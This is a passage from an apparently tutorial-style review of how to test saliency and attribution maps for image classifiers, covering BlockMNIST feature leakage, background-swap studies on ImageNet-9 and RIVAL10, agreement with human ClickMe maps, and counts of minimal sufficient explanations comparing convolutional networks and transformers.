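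Shah and colleagues acknowledge that DiffROAR assumes the retrained networks learn the same features as the original. The shape of the masks could also matter, as it does in ROAR. If adversarial training makes the gradient maps smoother, the highest- and lowest-ranked pixels would form larger patches, and that alone might change how much a new network can learn from them. To avoid both problems, Shah and colleagues also made a dataset in which they knew the discriminative region.

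### BlockMNIST

Each BlockMNIST image consists of two square blocks, one above the other. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label. The null block contains the same pattern of lines in every image, so it carries no information about the label. The order of the blocks is random.

All the networks, whether trained ordinarily or adversarially, reached 99.99% accuracy, which they couldn't have done without using the digit. Blanking out the null block left almost every prediction unchanged. A map of the discriminative region should therefore be bright on the digit and dark on the null block.

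The gradient maps of the adversarially trained networks were bright on the informative block, whereas those of the ordinary networks were bright on both blocks. This result held for a ResNet and a fully connected network, for other pairs of digits, and for all ten digits together.

Neither network needed the null block for its answers, and there was no accuracy gap between them. From the maps alone, however, one would conclude that only adversarial training had taught a network to ignore the null block. This result contradicts the kind of inference that credited ResNet's accuracy on meat spectra to filtering out uninformative regions.

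SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP and occlusion also highlighted the null block on the ordinary networks, and LRP sometimes highlighted only that block. The occlusion result is the most surprising, because occlusion measures the effect of actually changing the image. Presumably, covering part of the null block can change a class score without changing the predicted class. Shah and colleagues didn't test Grad-CAM.

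### Feature leakage

Shah and colleagues proposed that gradients highlight places where the digit could be as well as where it is, which they call feature leakage. A gradient measures how the score would change if a pixel changed, and drawing part of a digit in the null block could change the score because the digit appears there in other images.

In BlockMNIST-Top, a version of the dataset used to test this idea, the digit is always in the upper block. Ordinary networks trained on these images had gradient maps that highlighted the digit and left the null block dark. The null block had the same pattern of lines as before, so the pattern's edges alone can't have caused the earlier result. When the digit was in the lower block, the networks' accuracy was about 55%, close to chance, because they had learned to use only the upper block.

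Shah and colleagues then proved that leakage occurs in a simplified case. An input has $d$ blocks, and one of the first $d/2$, chosen at random, contains a fixed pattern $u^*$ multiplied by the label $y$, which is 1 or −1. Every block also contains a little noise $\eta g_i$:

$$x = [\eta g_1,\ \dots,\ y u^* + \eta g_j,\ \dots,\ \eta g_d].$$

The theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer of unlimited width. If gradient descent on such a network converges, it reaches a classifier that separates the two classes by the widest possible margin. Shah and colleagues proved that, when the noise is small enough ($\eta < 1/(10d)$), there is a widest-margin classifier whose gradient has the same size in each of the first $d/2$ blocks and is zero in the others. This gradient shows where the pattern can occur in the dataset, but not where it is in a given input.

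With ten blocks of one number each and no noise, the classifier is easy to write down. One of the first five numbers is 1 or −1, and all the others are 0. Let $s$ be the sum of the first five. The classifier

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 + s) - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - s)$$

equals 2 when the label is 1 and −2 when it is −1. It depends on the first five numbers only through their sum, so its gradient must be the same for all five.

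The theorem guarantees that such a classifier exists, but others could share the widest margin. In practice, trained networks with 10,000 hidden units gave equal weight to all five positions. After adversarial training against changes of up to 0.35 in each number, networks with the same architecture highlighted only the position that held the label.

This may be because a network has to ignore small values to resist an attack. If the label is 1, lowering each of the first five numbers by 0.35 lowers their sum from 1 to −0.75, and $f$ gives the wrong answer. To resist this, a network must respond only to the one large number, so its gradient is zero at the other positions.

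In this example, multiplying the gradient by the input would also correct the map, because only one input value is nonzero. This doesn't work on BlockMNIST, where the null block contains lines. Integrated gradients include such a multiplication and still highlighted the null block.

### Objects pasted into scenes

The tests so far check one network at a time or compare a trained network with a broken one. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) introduced BAM, a dataset for comparing two networks that both work. Yang and Kim pasted objects from ten classes, such as dogs and backpacks, into scenes from ten classes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, making 1,000 images for each of the 100 combinations. They trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene.

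They checked what each network relied on by removing either the object or the scene. The table gives the accuracy in per cent, and guessing would give 10:

| | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object in scene | 91.1 | 94.0 |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1 | 9.8 |
| Scene without the object | 9.7 | 95.5 |

So the object is essential to one network and slightly harmful to the other. For the same image, a good method should give the object a much higher value in the object network's map than in the scene network's. The model contrast score measures that difference:

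$$\mathrm{MCS} = G(f_{\text{object}}) - G(f_{\text{scene}}),$$

where $G(f)$ is the average value of network $f$'s map over the object's pixels, across correctly classified images, after scaling each map to run from 0 to 1. If the object averages 0.6 in one network's maps and 0.2 in the other's, the score is 0.4. The subtraction matters because a method that left every map blank would correctly give the object a low value in the scene network, but its contrast score would be zero.

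Grad-CAM recovered the difference best among the map methods. SmoothGrad came next, ahead of the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. TCAV scored highest overall, but it doesn't produce a map. It learns a concept such as "dog" from example images and measures how often that concept raises a class score.

Yang and Kim also compared networks that differed less. They trained ten scene networks, with a dog in every photograph of one scene class for the first network, two classes for the second, and so on up to all ten. Removing the dogs lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78% in the network trained with dogs only in that class, but only from 95% to 93% in the network trained with dogs in every class. The importance that Grad-CAM and TCAV assigned to the dogs closely followed this decline in their effect on accuracy. The other methods'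 results changed much less, and guided backpropagation showed the dog's edges for every network.

The plain gradient did badly in these comparisons between networks but well within a single network. In the scene network, it usually gave a pasted object a lower value than the part of the scene it covered, which is correct. A method that is reasonable for describing one network can therefore be poor for comparing two, so a published comparison of two classifiers needs evidence that its method works for comparing networks.

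### Logical functions and corner markers

In BAM, either the object or the scene determines the answer, but real classes often depend on combinations of features, or on several features that each suffice alone. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) studied such cases with logical functions, for which one can list every input and work out which parts determine the answer.

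If a network has to compute "A or B" and both inputs are true, either is enough, so one network could use A and another B. Their maps would differ, but both maps could be faithful and both networks perfectly accurate. For "A and B", a map has to include both inputs. Schwenke and Atzmueller used inputs that have no effect on the answer as a baseline, since these shouldn't score higher than an input the answer requires. None of the methods they analysed captured all the necessary information in every situation, and many gave irrelevant inputs a score above zero. They found that scores for pairs of inputs helped to distinguish the logical relations, which suggests that a map loses some information when it gives each input a single score.

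A planted marker is an easier test to run on photographs. As with the tag on the dog photographs, one could add a small white square to a corner of every training photograph of a car but not to the photographs of cats. If the network comes to rely on the square, its map of a cat photograph with the square added should be bright in that corner. A second network, trained without the square, provides the comparison. The test addresses whether the maps track what a network uses, which *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) covers after its lessons on saliency maps and Grad-CAM.

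Such a test has two problems. The first network may still be sensitive to the corner when the square is absent, because adding one would change its answer, so its gradient map may be bright on an empty corner. The test also resembles BlockMNIST-Top, where leakage disappeared, because the square never moves. Placing the square at random would make the test harder and more like most photographs. Saliency maps can fail even when cues are in fixed places, as the gradient maps of the dog-breed networks showed.

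### Photographs edited by AI

Image-editing tools now provide a more realistic kind of planted region. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) trained detectors to recognise AI-generated photographs in online shop reviews. They also had 368 photographs that an AI tool had only partly changed, with the intended area of change outlined. One detector flagged 19 of these edits and an improved one flagged 142.

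To test the maps, they deleted the highlighted region and measured how far the detector's score fell, compared with deleting a region chosen by a random map. No method did measurably better than random for the weaker detector, but 12 of 17 maps did for the stronger one. The methods that alter the input and measure the effect did best, while no variant of Grad-CAM did better than random. Grad-CAM's success on BAM evidently doesn't extend to every network and task.

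On localisation, by contrast, the paper's own combined map matched the outlines best, but it did no better than a blob in the centre of the photograph, which someone could draw without running the detector. Half of the edits also had at least 17.5% of their changed area outside the outline, so even in these images the informative region was known only roughly.

The two detectors had the same architecture, and the gap between them came from how their training photographs were compressed. The real and generated photographs came in different file formats. For the weaker detector, the researchers recompressed only the generated ones, while for the stronger detector they gave both groups the same final compression. They then trained detectors with each kind of compression, with and without features that measure traces of compression, using three random seeds for each combination. Equal compression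 raised the area under the precision–recall curve by an average of 0.176 (standard error 0.009), and dropping the features made no difference on average. Because compression affects the whole photograph, comparing the bright spots on two heatmaps would probably not have revealed this cause.

### From planted regions to natural images

Yang and Kim argue that a method that fails on simple images will probably fail on more complicated ones, but that success on simple images doesn't guarantee success on complicated ones. The first claim is most convincing when the reason for the failure is clear and also applies to the complicated images. For example, the αβ-rule loses information about the class because of how it multiplies relevance through the layers, and this happens on natural images too. Guided backpropagation is a less clear case, because it failed on images with a single object and passed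 on images with several.

Success on these tests carries over better to real tasks that resemble them. In the meat spectra, a given chemical feature always appears at about the same position, as the digit does in BlockMNIST-Top, so leakage is less of a worry. Animals in photographs and tumours in scans appear in different places, so a method that has passed only a test with a fixed marker has not been tested on the main difficulty.

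Planted regions also tend to be either decisive or useless, and most of these tests use networks of one architecture. Two real classifiers may both use the background, one slightly more than the other, and their maps may also differ in resolution. The scene networks with varying numbers of dogs come closest, but they were all ResNet-50s.

Researchers can run a similar test on their own data by planting a cue in it. Before comparing a convolutional network with a transformer on brain scans, for example, they could train both with and without a faint marker at varying positions, then check whether a method's maps show the known difference in each architecture. Success would be some evidence for the first two of the four steps, that the maps are faithful and comparable, at least for cues like the marker. Explaining the accuracy gap on the original scans would still require a separate experiment.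 Even in BAM and BlockMNIST, the researchers confirmed what the networks relied on by removing a region and measuring the effect on the answers.

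## Do more accurate image classifiers ignore the background?

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attributed ResNet's accuracy on meat spectra to its ability to filter out uninformative regions. Researchers can test this idea directly on photographs, across many networks, by cutting out the object and changing everything around it. If filtering makes networks more accurate, the more accurate ones should lose less accuracy when the background changes.

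### Swapping backgrounds on ImageNet-9

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built ImageNet-9 from ImageNet photographs of nine broad classes, such as dogs, vehicles and fish, with 450 test photographs in each. They then made several altered versions. One covers the object with strips of the surrounding background. Two others paste the object onto a new background, which comes either from another photograph of the same class or from a randomly chosen class. Both pasted versions have the same rough edges and other traces of editing, so the difference between them mostly measures the effect of the background's class:

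$$\text{background gap} = \mathrm{Acc}(\text{same-class background}) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{random background}).$$

The table gives results in per cent for five networks trained on ImageNet. Guessing would give 11%.

| Accuracy on ImageNet | Original photographs | Background only | Same-class background | Random background | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67.9 | 91.0 | 15.7 | 69.7 | 56.1 | 13.6 |
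| 77.2 | 95.6 | 11.9 | 79.7 | 67.8 | 11.9 |
| 77.6 | 96.2 | 17.8 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 6.0 |
| 78.5 | 95.8 | 20.7 | 81.7 | 73.0 | 8.7 |
| 80.0 | 96.8 | 20.6 | 85.4 | 77.6 | 7.8 |

The more accurate networks did not ignore the background. When shown only the background, the two best networks named the right class about 21% of the time, more often than the other three. Part of that score may come from the size of the rectangle covering the object, since a network trained only on cut-out objects also reached about 23% on background-only images. The background gap tended to be smaller for the better networks. Xiao and colleagues concluded that more accurate networks make more use of backgrounds but are also less affected by changes in them.

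Whether the claim about robustness holds depends on the measure, because the same proportional increase in errors amounts to fewer percentage points for a network that makes fewer errors. Random backgrounds raised the error rate of MobileNetV3, the least accurate network, from 30.3% to 43.9%, an increase of 45%. They raised the most accurate network's error rate from 14.6% to 22.4%, an increase of 53%. The increases for the three networks in between were 59%, 34% and 48%. So dependence on the background falls as accuracy rises when measured in percentage points, but shows no clear trend when measured as a proportional increase in errors.

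### Why dependence on the background can narrow the accuracy gap

Suppose that weaker networks do depend more on the background. With same-class backgrounds, ResNet-50 (77.6% on ImageNet) beats MobileNetV3 by 12.6 points. With random backgrounds it wins by 20.2. The difference of 7.6 points is also the difference between their background gaps, 13.6 and 6.0. This follows from the definition. If $S$ and $W$ are the accuracies of the stronger and weaker networks and $B_S$ and $B_W$ are their background gaps, then

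$$(S_{\text{random}} - W_{\text{random}}) - (S_{\text{same}} - W_{\text{same}}) = B_W - B_S.$$

So when the weaker network has the larger background gap, backgrounds that match the object bring the two networks closer in accuracy. Most backgrounds in an ordinary test set match, and they help the weaker network just as the copyright tag helped the Fisher classifier recognize horses. Its greater dependence on backgrounds therefore can't explain its lower score on that test set, unless relying on them during training kept it from learning the objects properly.

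A retraining test by Xiao and colleagues is relevant to that exception. They trained a network on photographs with random backgrounds, so that only the object was informative. On random test backgrounds it scored 17.3 points higher than a network trained on the original photographs, and its saliency maps for two examples highlighted more of the object. But it was less accurate on original photographs, so learning to ignore the background did not make it better at the ordinary test. Some of that loss may come from training on pasted pictures. Comparing it with a network trained on same-class backgrounds would help to measure how much.

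Dependence on the background can also vary widely with almost no difference in accuracy. A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet scored 96.2% on the original photographs and had a background gap of 6.0 points, while one trained only on the nine broad classes scored 96.3% and had a gap of 14.3 points. To find out why, Xiao and colleagues tried training on finer classes, which reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and on more photographs, which hardly changed it, so the cause is still unclear.

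### Noise on the object or on the background

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, left the photographs whole and added random noise to one region at a time. They collected outlines of the objects in about 26,000 ImageNet photographs of ten classes, a dataset they called RIVAL10. Let $a_{fg}$ be a network's accuracy when the noise is on the object (the foreground), $a_{bg}$ its accuracy when the noise is on the background, and $\bar a$ the average of the two. The relative foreground sensitivity is

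$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\ 1 - \bar a)}.$$

The denominator is the largest difference possible for that average, so RFS runs from −1 to 1. A positive value means noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background. If the accuracies are 60% with a noisy object and 80% with a noisy background, RFS is 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. If they are 94% and 98%, the difference is only 4 points, but RFS is 0.04/0.08, or 0.5. Unlike the background gap, RFS corrects for the smaller differences possible when accuracy is high.

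Moayeri and colleagues kept each pretrained network fixed, trained a new final layer for the ten classes, and tested it at seven noise levels. Every network scored above 90% on clean photographs. More accurate networks did not always have higher RFS. DeiT, a vision transformer trained on heavily altered copies of photographs, was slightly more accurate than the original vision transformer (ViT) at all three sizes they compared, but its RFS was much lower. For the small versions, DeiT's accuracy was 99.3% and ViT's was 99.0%.

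Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest RFS. They were also less accurate than ordinary ones (93.8% against 99.1% for ResNet-50), which fits the filtering idea. But a milder form of adversarial training gave 97.3% accuracy with about the same RFS, so accuracy rose by 3.5 points without any clear change in relative dependence on the background.

Neither convolutional networks nor transformers were consistently more sensitive to the object. With weak noise, transformers sometimes had a lower RFS than ResNets. As the noise grew, RFS rose in transformers and stayed mostly stable in ResNets. The results also varied with the kind of object, and for ships and birds, noise on the background often did more harm than noise on the object.

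Moayeri and colleagues drew Grad-CAM maps for the same networks and measured how much they overlapped with the outlined objects. Average overlap was similar across networks despite the large differences in RFS. Adversarially trained ResNets and DeiTs both had low RFS, but their maps lay well on the object. Adversarially trained ResNets depended most on the background in the noise test, yet their maps suggested that they made little use of it. The maps were more useful for finding particular shortcuts. Sorting photographs by how little of the map lay on the object turned up ships where the map highlighted the water and birds where it highlighted twigs.

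Like masking tests, noise tests can mislead because networks may differ in how well they handle unfamiliar inputs. The size of the region probably doesn't explain the results, since fixing the total noise instead of the noise per pixel barely changed them. In Xiao and colleagues' test, which uses no noise, adversarial training also did not reduce dependence on the background.

### Comparing 84 networks with people

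Another way to judge a map is to compare it with the regions people find important. Players of the online game ClickMe revealed the parts of a photograph they thought would help a network recognise the object. Their clicks provide human importance maps for about 196,000 ImageNet photographs. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) compared such maps with the input gradient maps of 84 networks. For each photograph, they ranked the pixels in both maps and correlated the rankings. They divided the average correlation by 0.66, the correlation between maps from two halves of the players, so 100% means that a network's maps match human maps as well as human maps match each other.

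Agreement between the networks' maps and the regions people selected peaked at 38% for DenseNet121, then fell as networks became more accurate. The most accurate network, a ConvNeXt with 85.8% accuracy on ImageNet, reached 22%. BagNet33's maps matched people's selections equally well, though its accuracy was only 63%. The networks' maps included more of the surroundings than people's selections did, so agreement should have risen if better networks were learning to ignore the background.

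But a gradient map may not show what a network relies on, as the BlockMNIST experiments showed. These scores are also low. As a control, Fel and colleagues averaged all the players' maps into one map, which is brightest near the centre, and compared it with each individual human map. Only half of the 84 networks scored higher than this average map, which is the same for every photograph.

Fel and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't need maps from the networks. People and networks decided whether a photograph showed an animal when only some of its most important pixels were visible. The researchers measured how quickly accuracy rose as more pixels appeared. Here too, the more accurate networks tended to resemble people less.

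They then trained four networks to agree with people. Besides the usual classification loss, training minimised the difference between the network's gradient map $g$ and the human map $h$. Leaving out a standard penalty on large weights, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_i \big\| z(P_i(g))^+ - z(P_i(h))^+ \big\|.$$

Here $P_i$ reduces a map to one of several resolutions, $z$ rescales it to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the plus sign keeps only the above-average values. For a vision transformer, agreement with people rose from 28.7% to 72.6% and ImageNet accuracy rose by 4 points. Both also rose for VGG-16 and ResNet-50. For EfficientNet-B0, agreement rose substantially but accuracy hardly changed.

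These gains may have come from the networks learning to ignore irrelevant regions, or the extra task may have helped them generalise regardless of what the human maps contain. Training the same networks to match human maps from other photographs would distinguish between these explanations. Retraining probably changed more than the networks' saliency maps, because the retrained networks also behaved more like people in the animal test, which their training did not target.

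### Higher accuracy and closer agreement from one change

Chamas, Khalfaoui-Hassani and Masquelier (2024), in *Dilated Convolution with Learnable Spacings makes visual models more aligned with humans*, compared matched pairs of networks. Their method, DCLS, spreads a filter's weights over a wider area and learns where to place them, which widens the filter's window without adding parameters. They put it into eight networks and compared the networks' maps with ClickMe's. They reported that it generally improved both accuracy and agreement with people. The table shows each network before and after the change:

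| | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Correlation with human maps |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 82.1 → 82.5 | 0.731 → 0.745 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 83.2 → 83.7 | 0.768 → 0.782 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.8 → 84.1 | 0.757 → 0.785 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.8 → 78.4 | 0.713 → 0.726 |
| ConvFormer | 83.0 → 83.1 | 0.715 → 0.716 |
| CAFormer | 83.7 → 83.6 | 0.557 → 0.601 |
| FastViT-SA24 | 81.1 → 82.5 | 0.793 → 0.775 |
| FastViT-SA36 | 82.9 → 82.7 | 0.770 → 0.771 |

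Accuracy and agreement both rose in five of the eight pairs. In the other three they moved in opposite directions, and the largest gain in accuracy, 1.4 points for FastViT-SA24, came with a drop in agreement. Some changes in agreement are too small to interpret, because three training runs of ConvNeXt-T with DCLS differed by about 0.004, more than the change for ConvFormer or FastViT-SA36.

Ordinary Grad-CAM gave essentially random maps for CAFormer and ConvFormer, so Chamas and colleagues computed the agreement scores with a modified version and chose the threshold that worked best on the ClickMe data. With ordinary Grad-CAM, accuracy and agreement both rose in only four pairs.

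Even in those pairs, closer agreement with people may not be the reason for the higher accuracy. A wider window could improve accuracy by letting the network combine more distant features, and could separately produce broader maps that look more like human clicks. Chamas and colleagues found no sign that more accurate networks agree less with people, and they attributed the conflict with Fel and colleagues' results to the choice of map. If they are right, the relation between accuracy and agreement depends partly on the explanation method.

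### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent networks still depend on backgrounds. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted objects onto backgrounds from photographs of other ImageNet classes. They ranked how closely classes are related by how similarly ten trained classifiers represent them. Averaged over backgrounds, accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points from the most closely related classes to the least, and it fell in all 35 networks they tested. But on some backgrounds, especially human surroundings such as rooms and roads, accuracy rose as the mismatch grew.

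Bersch and colleagues also tested the networks on backgrounds alone. BEiT and ConvNeXt networks did best, with the right class among their top five predictions for up to about 40% of images, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. Both families include some of the most accurate networks on ImageNet, so this supports Xiao and colleagues' finding that more accurate networks retain information about the background.

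The errors of one vision transformer, ViT-B/16, show another reason why maps can mislead. In some of them, many patches of the image supported the right class, and that class was among the network's top five predictions in 98.7% of these cases. Two networks could therefore both detect the object, but one could be less accurate because it combines the evidence badly. Maps that are bright on the object for both networks would not show this difference.

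Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, tested whether stronger networks lose less accuracy when objects appear on difficult backgrounds. Li pasted eight kinds of object onto eight kinds of background and used 20 networks to find the hardest pairing, which included aeroplanes with buildings and trucks with the sea. Li then tested 20 other networks on new photographs. To limit the effect of pasting itself, Li averaged over the 14 networks whose number of correct answers hardly changed when each object was pasted back onto its own surroundings. Their accuracy was 50.3% with random pairings and 43.7% with the hardest one. Weaker networks tended to lose more, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between ImageNet accuracy and the size of the loss. The correlation was −0.91 on the photographs Li had used to choose the pairing.

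Model size and training data may have separate effects on how much a classifier relies on the background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) compared versions of CLIP, a network trained on images with captions. Larger versions were more accurate but still made many errors caused by the background, while versions trained on carefully selected data relied on the background less.

When networks are about equally accurate, their ranking by how much they rely on the background can depend on the baseline. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) uses ImageNet-9 to compare three ways of training an image encoder with captions. Between the original photographs and versions with random backgrounds, accuracy fell by 17.2 points for its own method, 18.1 for SigLIP and 18.7 for InfoNCE. But these losses include the damage from cutting out objects and pasting them. Measured from objects pasted onto same-class backgrounds, the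 losses are 11.3, 11.1 and 12.1 points, so SigLIP loses slightly less than the paper's own method.

*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) combines heatmaps with background removal. A diffusion classifier uses an image generator and chooses the label whose description lets the generator reconstruct the image with the least error. The paper found that this error was concentrated on the background. Removing the background lowered the diffusion classifier's accuracy to 81.3%, while an ordinary classifier reached 97.1%, about the same as on unaltered images. Accuracy should have risen if the background were only a distraction. The diffusion classifier may use the background as evidence, or it may handle blank surroundings badly.

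### From a trend to one pair of networks

The 20 networks in Li's test ranged from 68% to 89% accuracy on ImageNet, but researchers often compare networks that are only a point or two apart. The six networks with accuracies between 80% and 83% lost between 3.2 and 8.4 points on the hardest pairing, a large part of the full range of 1.8 to 11.5. Two of the six, XCiT-S24 and ReXNet-R, were both 82.6% accurate but lost 3.2 and 7.7 points respectively. The uncertainty intervals overlap (−0.3 to 6.6 and 4.0 to 11.4), so the true difference may be smaller. Both networks classified the same images, so comparing their answers image by image would give a more precise estimate of the difference.

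Extra training data might also explain the trend, by improving accuracy and separately reducing dependence on the background. In Li's test, networks trained only on the standard ImageNet set lost 7.2 points, while those with further training data lost 4.6. ReXNet-R and XCiT-S24 are an exception to this pattern, since only ReXNet-R had extra data.

Even when a pair of networks fits the trend, we need a separate test to find out why one is more accurate. The more accurate network might lose less accuracy on unusual backgrounds but be better overall only because it distinguishes similar dog breeds, which it would do on any background. Retraining both networks on photographs with uninformative backgrounds would show whether the accuracy gap narrows. Removing the background from brain scans allows a similar test.

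Fel and colleagues' results show that the effect of an intervention can be the opposite of what a trend suggests. Across their 84 networks, higher accuracy generally went with less agreement with people, but training a vision transformer for agreement raised its accuracy by 4 points.

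## Convolutional networks against transformers: counting explanations over thousands of images

Tests with altered backgrounds measure whether a network depends on a region, but not how it combines several regions into an answer. Two networks might both use a bird's beak, wing and tail, but one might need all three while the other needs only two. A heatmap with one score per pixel can't show that difference. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) measured it by counting the combinations of patches that support an answer, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs and 13 networks, in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*. They also changed parts of two networks to find what caused the differences.

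### Minimal sufficient explanations

The counts build on a search method that Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) introduced in *One Explanation is Not Enough*. It divides a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of patches and runs the classifier with only some of the 49 patches visible. Jiang and colleagues filled the rest with a heavily blurred copy of the photograph. Let $f_c(I)$ be the probability of the predicted class $c$ for the full image, and $f_c(N)$ its probability when only the patches in the set $N$ are visible. The set is a minimal sufficient explanation if it keeps at least 90% of the full-image probability and no smaller set within it does:

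$$f_c(N) \ge 0.9\, f_c(I), \qquad \max_{n \subset N} f_c(n) < 0.9\, f_c(I).$$

There are more than 500 trillion combinations of 49 patches, so the method uses a beam search, which follows only the most promising ones. It starts with the few patches that a saliency map ranks highest. It then tries adding other patches to each one, keeps the combinations with the highest probability, and repeats until they reach the 90% threshold. Jiang and colleagues kept five combinations at each step.

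Shitole and colleagues found that, for a VGG network, ten or fewer patches, at most about a fifth of the photograph, were enough for 80% of ImageNet's validation photographs. The ten patches that Grad-CAM ranked highest were enough for only about half. Many photographs had more than one explanation, so a single map can leave out a region that would be enough on its own.

### Counting sub-explanations

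A sub-explanation is a smaller set of patches within a minimal sufficient explanation. By definition it keeps less than 90% of the full-image probability, but it might keep 80% or only 10%. To measure how much rem 

ains, Jiang and colleagues deleted one patch at a time from each explanation, then one more from each resulting set, and so on. They stopped deleting patches from a set once its probability fell below half the full-image value, and counted the sets that stayed above that threshold.

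Suppose two networks both give a photograph of a bird a probability of 0.80, and for both the beak, wing and tail form a minimal sufficient explanation. A sub-explanation counts if its probability is at least 0.40. These are invented probabilities:

| Visible patches | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Beak, wing and tail | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Beak and wing | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Beak and tail | 0.56 | 0.32 |
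| Wing and tail | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Beak | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Wing | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Tail | 0.20 | not tested |

Network A has four sub-explanations: the three pairs and the beak alone. Network B has one, the beak and wing. Jiang and colleagues call behaviour like A's compositional, because each patch adds some confidence and losing one removes only part of it. B's behaviour is closer to a logical "and". But B could still recognise a bird with a hidden wing if it had a separate explanation, such as the eye and legs. Jiang and colleagues call this reliance on several alternative sets of patches disjunctive.

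### Large differences between networks

The table shows averages per photograph for eight of the 13 networks, with sub-explanations counted at the 50% threshold. Swin-T, DeiT-S and PiT-S are transformers. ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network with many design choices taken from transformers. The distilled versions were also trained to reproduce the predictions of a convolutional network.

| | Explanations | Patches in each | Sub-explanations | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
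|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original training | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 | 76.1 |
| ResNet50-C2, modern training | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 | 80.0 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 | 82.1 |
| Swin-T | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 | 81.2 |
| DeiT-S | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 | 79.9 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 | 81.2 |
| PiT-S | 7.9 | 7.5 | 3,862 | 80.9 |
| PiT-S, distilled | 10.1 | 5.9 | 334 | 81.9 |

ConvNeXt-T and the undistilled transformers had thousands of sub-explanations, and the other networks had hundreds. These differences exceeded the variation between random seeds. Over three training runs, Swin-T averaged 6,349 (standard deviation 488), DeiT-S 3,731 (1,257), distilled DeiT-S 432 (65) and a ResNet50 with modern training 214 (68).

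The averages don't describe a typical photograph. An explanation with eight patches contains 254 smaller sets, so 8.9 explanations of that size could have at most about 2,260 sub-explanations. Swin-T's average is 7,268, so some photographs must have much larger explanations, unless the count includes the same set several times when patches are deleted in different orders. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the networks behave similarly on many photographs and that the trend appears only over a large dataset.

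### Changing the normalisation

Jiang and colleagues first suspected that the wide windows of ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T caused their high counts of sub-explanations. They retrained ConvNeXt-T with 3 × 3 filters and Swin-T with smaller attention windows in its first two stages, and the counts fell by about 40%. That still left thousands, so they also changed the normalisation.

Normalisation rescales the values inside a network, $\hat{x} = (x - \mu)/\sigma$, and its variants differ in which values they use to compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Batch normalisation, common in older convolutional networks, computes them separately for each feature map over a batch of training images. Layer normalisation, common in transformers, computes them across the feature maps of a single image. Group normalisation computes them within groups of a single image's feature maps.

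| | Sub-explanations | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, original | 5,360 | 82.1 |
| Smaller filters, layer normalisation | 3,090 | 81.3 |
| Smaller filters, group normalisation | 7,477 | 82.0 |
| Smaller filters, batch normalisation | 673 | 80.8 |
| Swin-T, original | 7,268 | 81.2 |
| Smaller windows, layer normalisation | 4,276 | 81.1 |
| Smaller windows, group normalisation | 7,039 | 81.1 |
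| Smaller windows, batch normalisation | 943 | 80.6 |

Replacing layer normalisation with batch normalisation cut the count by almost 80% in both families. This is much better evidence of a cause than comparing ResNet50 with Swin-T, which differ in many ways. The size of the explanations can't account for the fall. Both ConvNeXt versions had 9.3 explanations per photograph, averaging 6.6 patches under layer normalisation and 6.5 under batch normalisation.

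Jiang and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation lets a few feature maps dominate, because it never rescales them relative to one another. They found that the most active feature maps stood out much more in the versions with batch normalisation. If the answer depends on a few strong features, hiding one of them hurts the classification more.

Another possible reason is that batch normalisation usually applies stored values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from training to every test image, whereas the other two methods compute them for each image. The stored values may not suit a photograph that is mostly blurred. Recomputing them on blurred photographs and repeating the count would help distinguish the two explanations. Batch normalisation isn't necessary for a low count, since distillation also lowered the count in transformers with layer normalisation.

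### Why the counts don't explain an accuracy gap

Jiang and colleagues write that these changes did not reduce performance on ImageNet, but in their figures batch normalisation lowered it by 0.5 points in each family. Three training runs of Swin-T differed by only about 0.05 points, so the drop is probably real, though it is tiny compared with the change in the counts.

Within each family, the versions with more sub-explanations tended to be slightly more accurate, but distillation is evidence against the idea that compositional behaviour helps. It cut the number of sub-explanations to a fifth for DeiT-S and to less than a tenth for PiT-S, yet their accuracy rose by 1.3 and 1.0 points. Other consequences of training can easily outweigh whatever effect the counts have on accuracy.

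Sub-explanation counts could mislead a reader about why Swin-T is more accurate than ResNet50. Swin-T is 5.1 points more accurate and has 24 times as many sub-explanations. Modern training raised ResNet50's accuracy by 3.9 points, closing most of the gap, but Swin-T still had about 13 times as many sub-explanations. There is good evidence that the two networks behave differently and that normalisation is one cause, but neither the difference nor normalisation explains much of the accuracy gap.

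### Testing one network with another's map

Jiang and colleagues also asked whether networks use the same parts of a photograph. In cross-testing, one network's saliency map determines the order in which parts of a blurred photograph become visible, and a second network classifies the result. The score is based on the area $s$ under the second network's insertion curve. To compare networks with different levels of confidence, Jiang and colleagues rescaled it:

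$$\bar{s} = \frac{s - b}{t - b},$$

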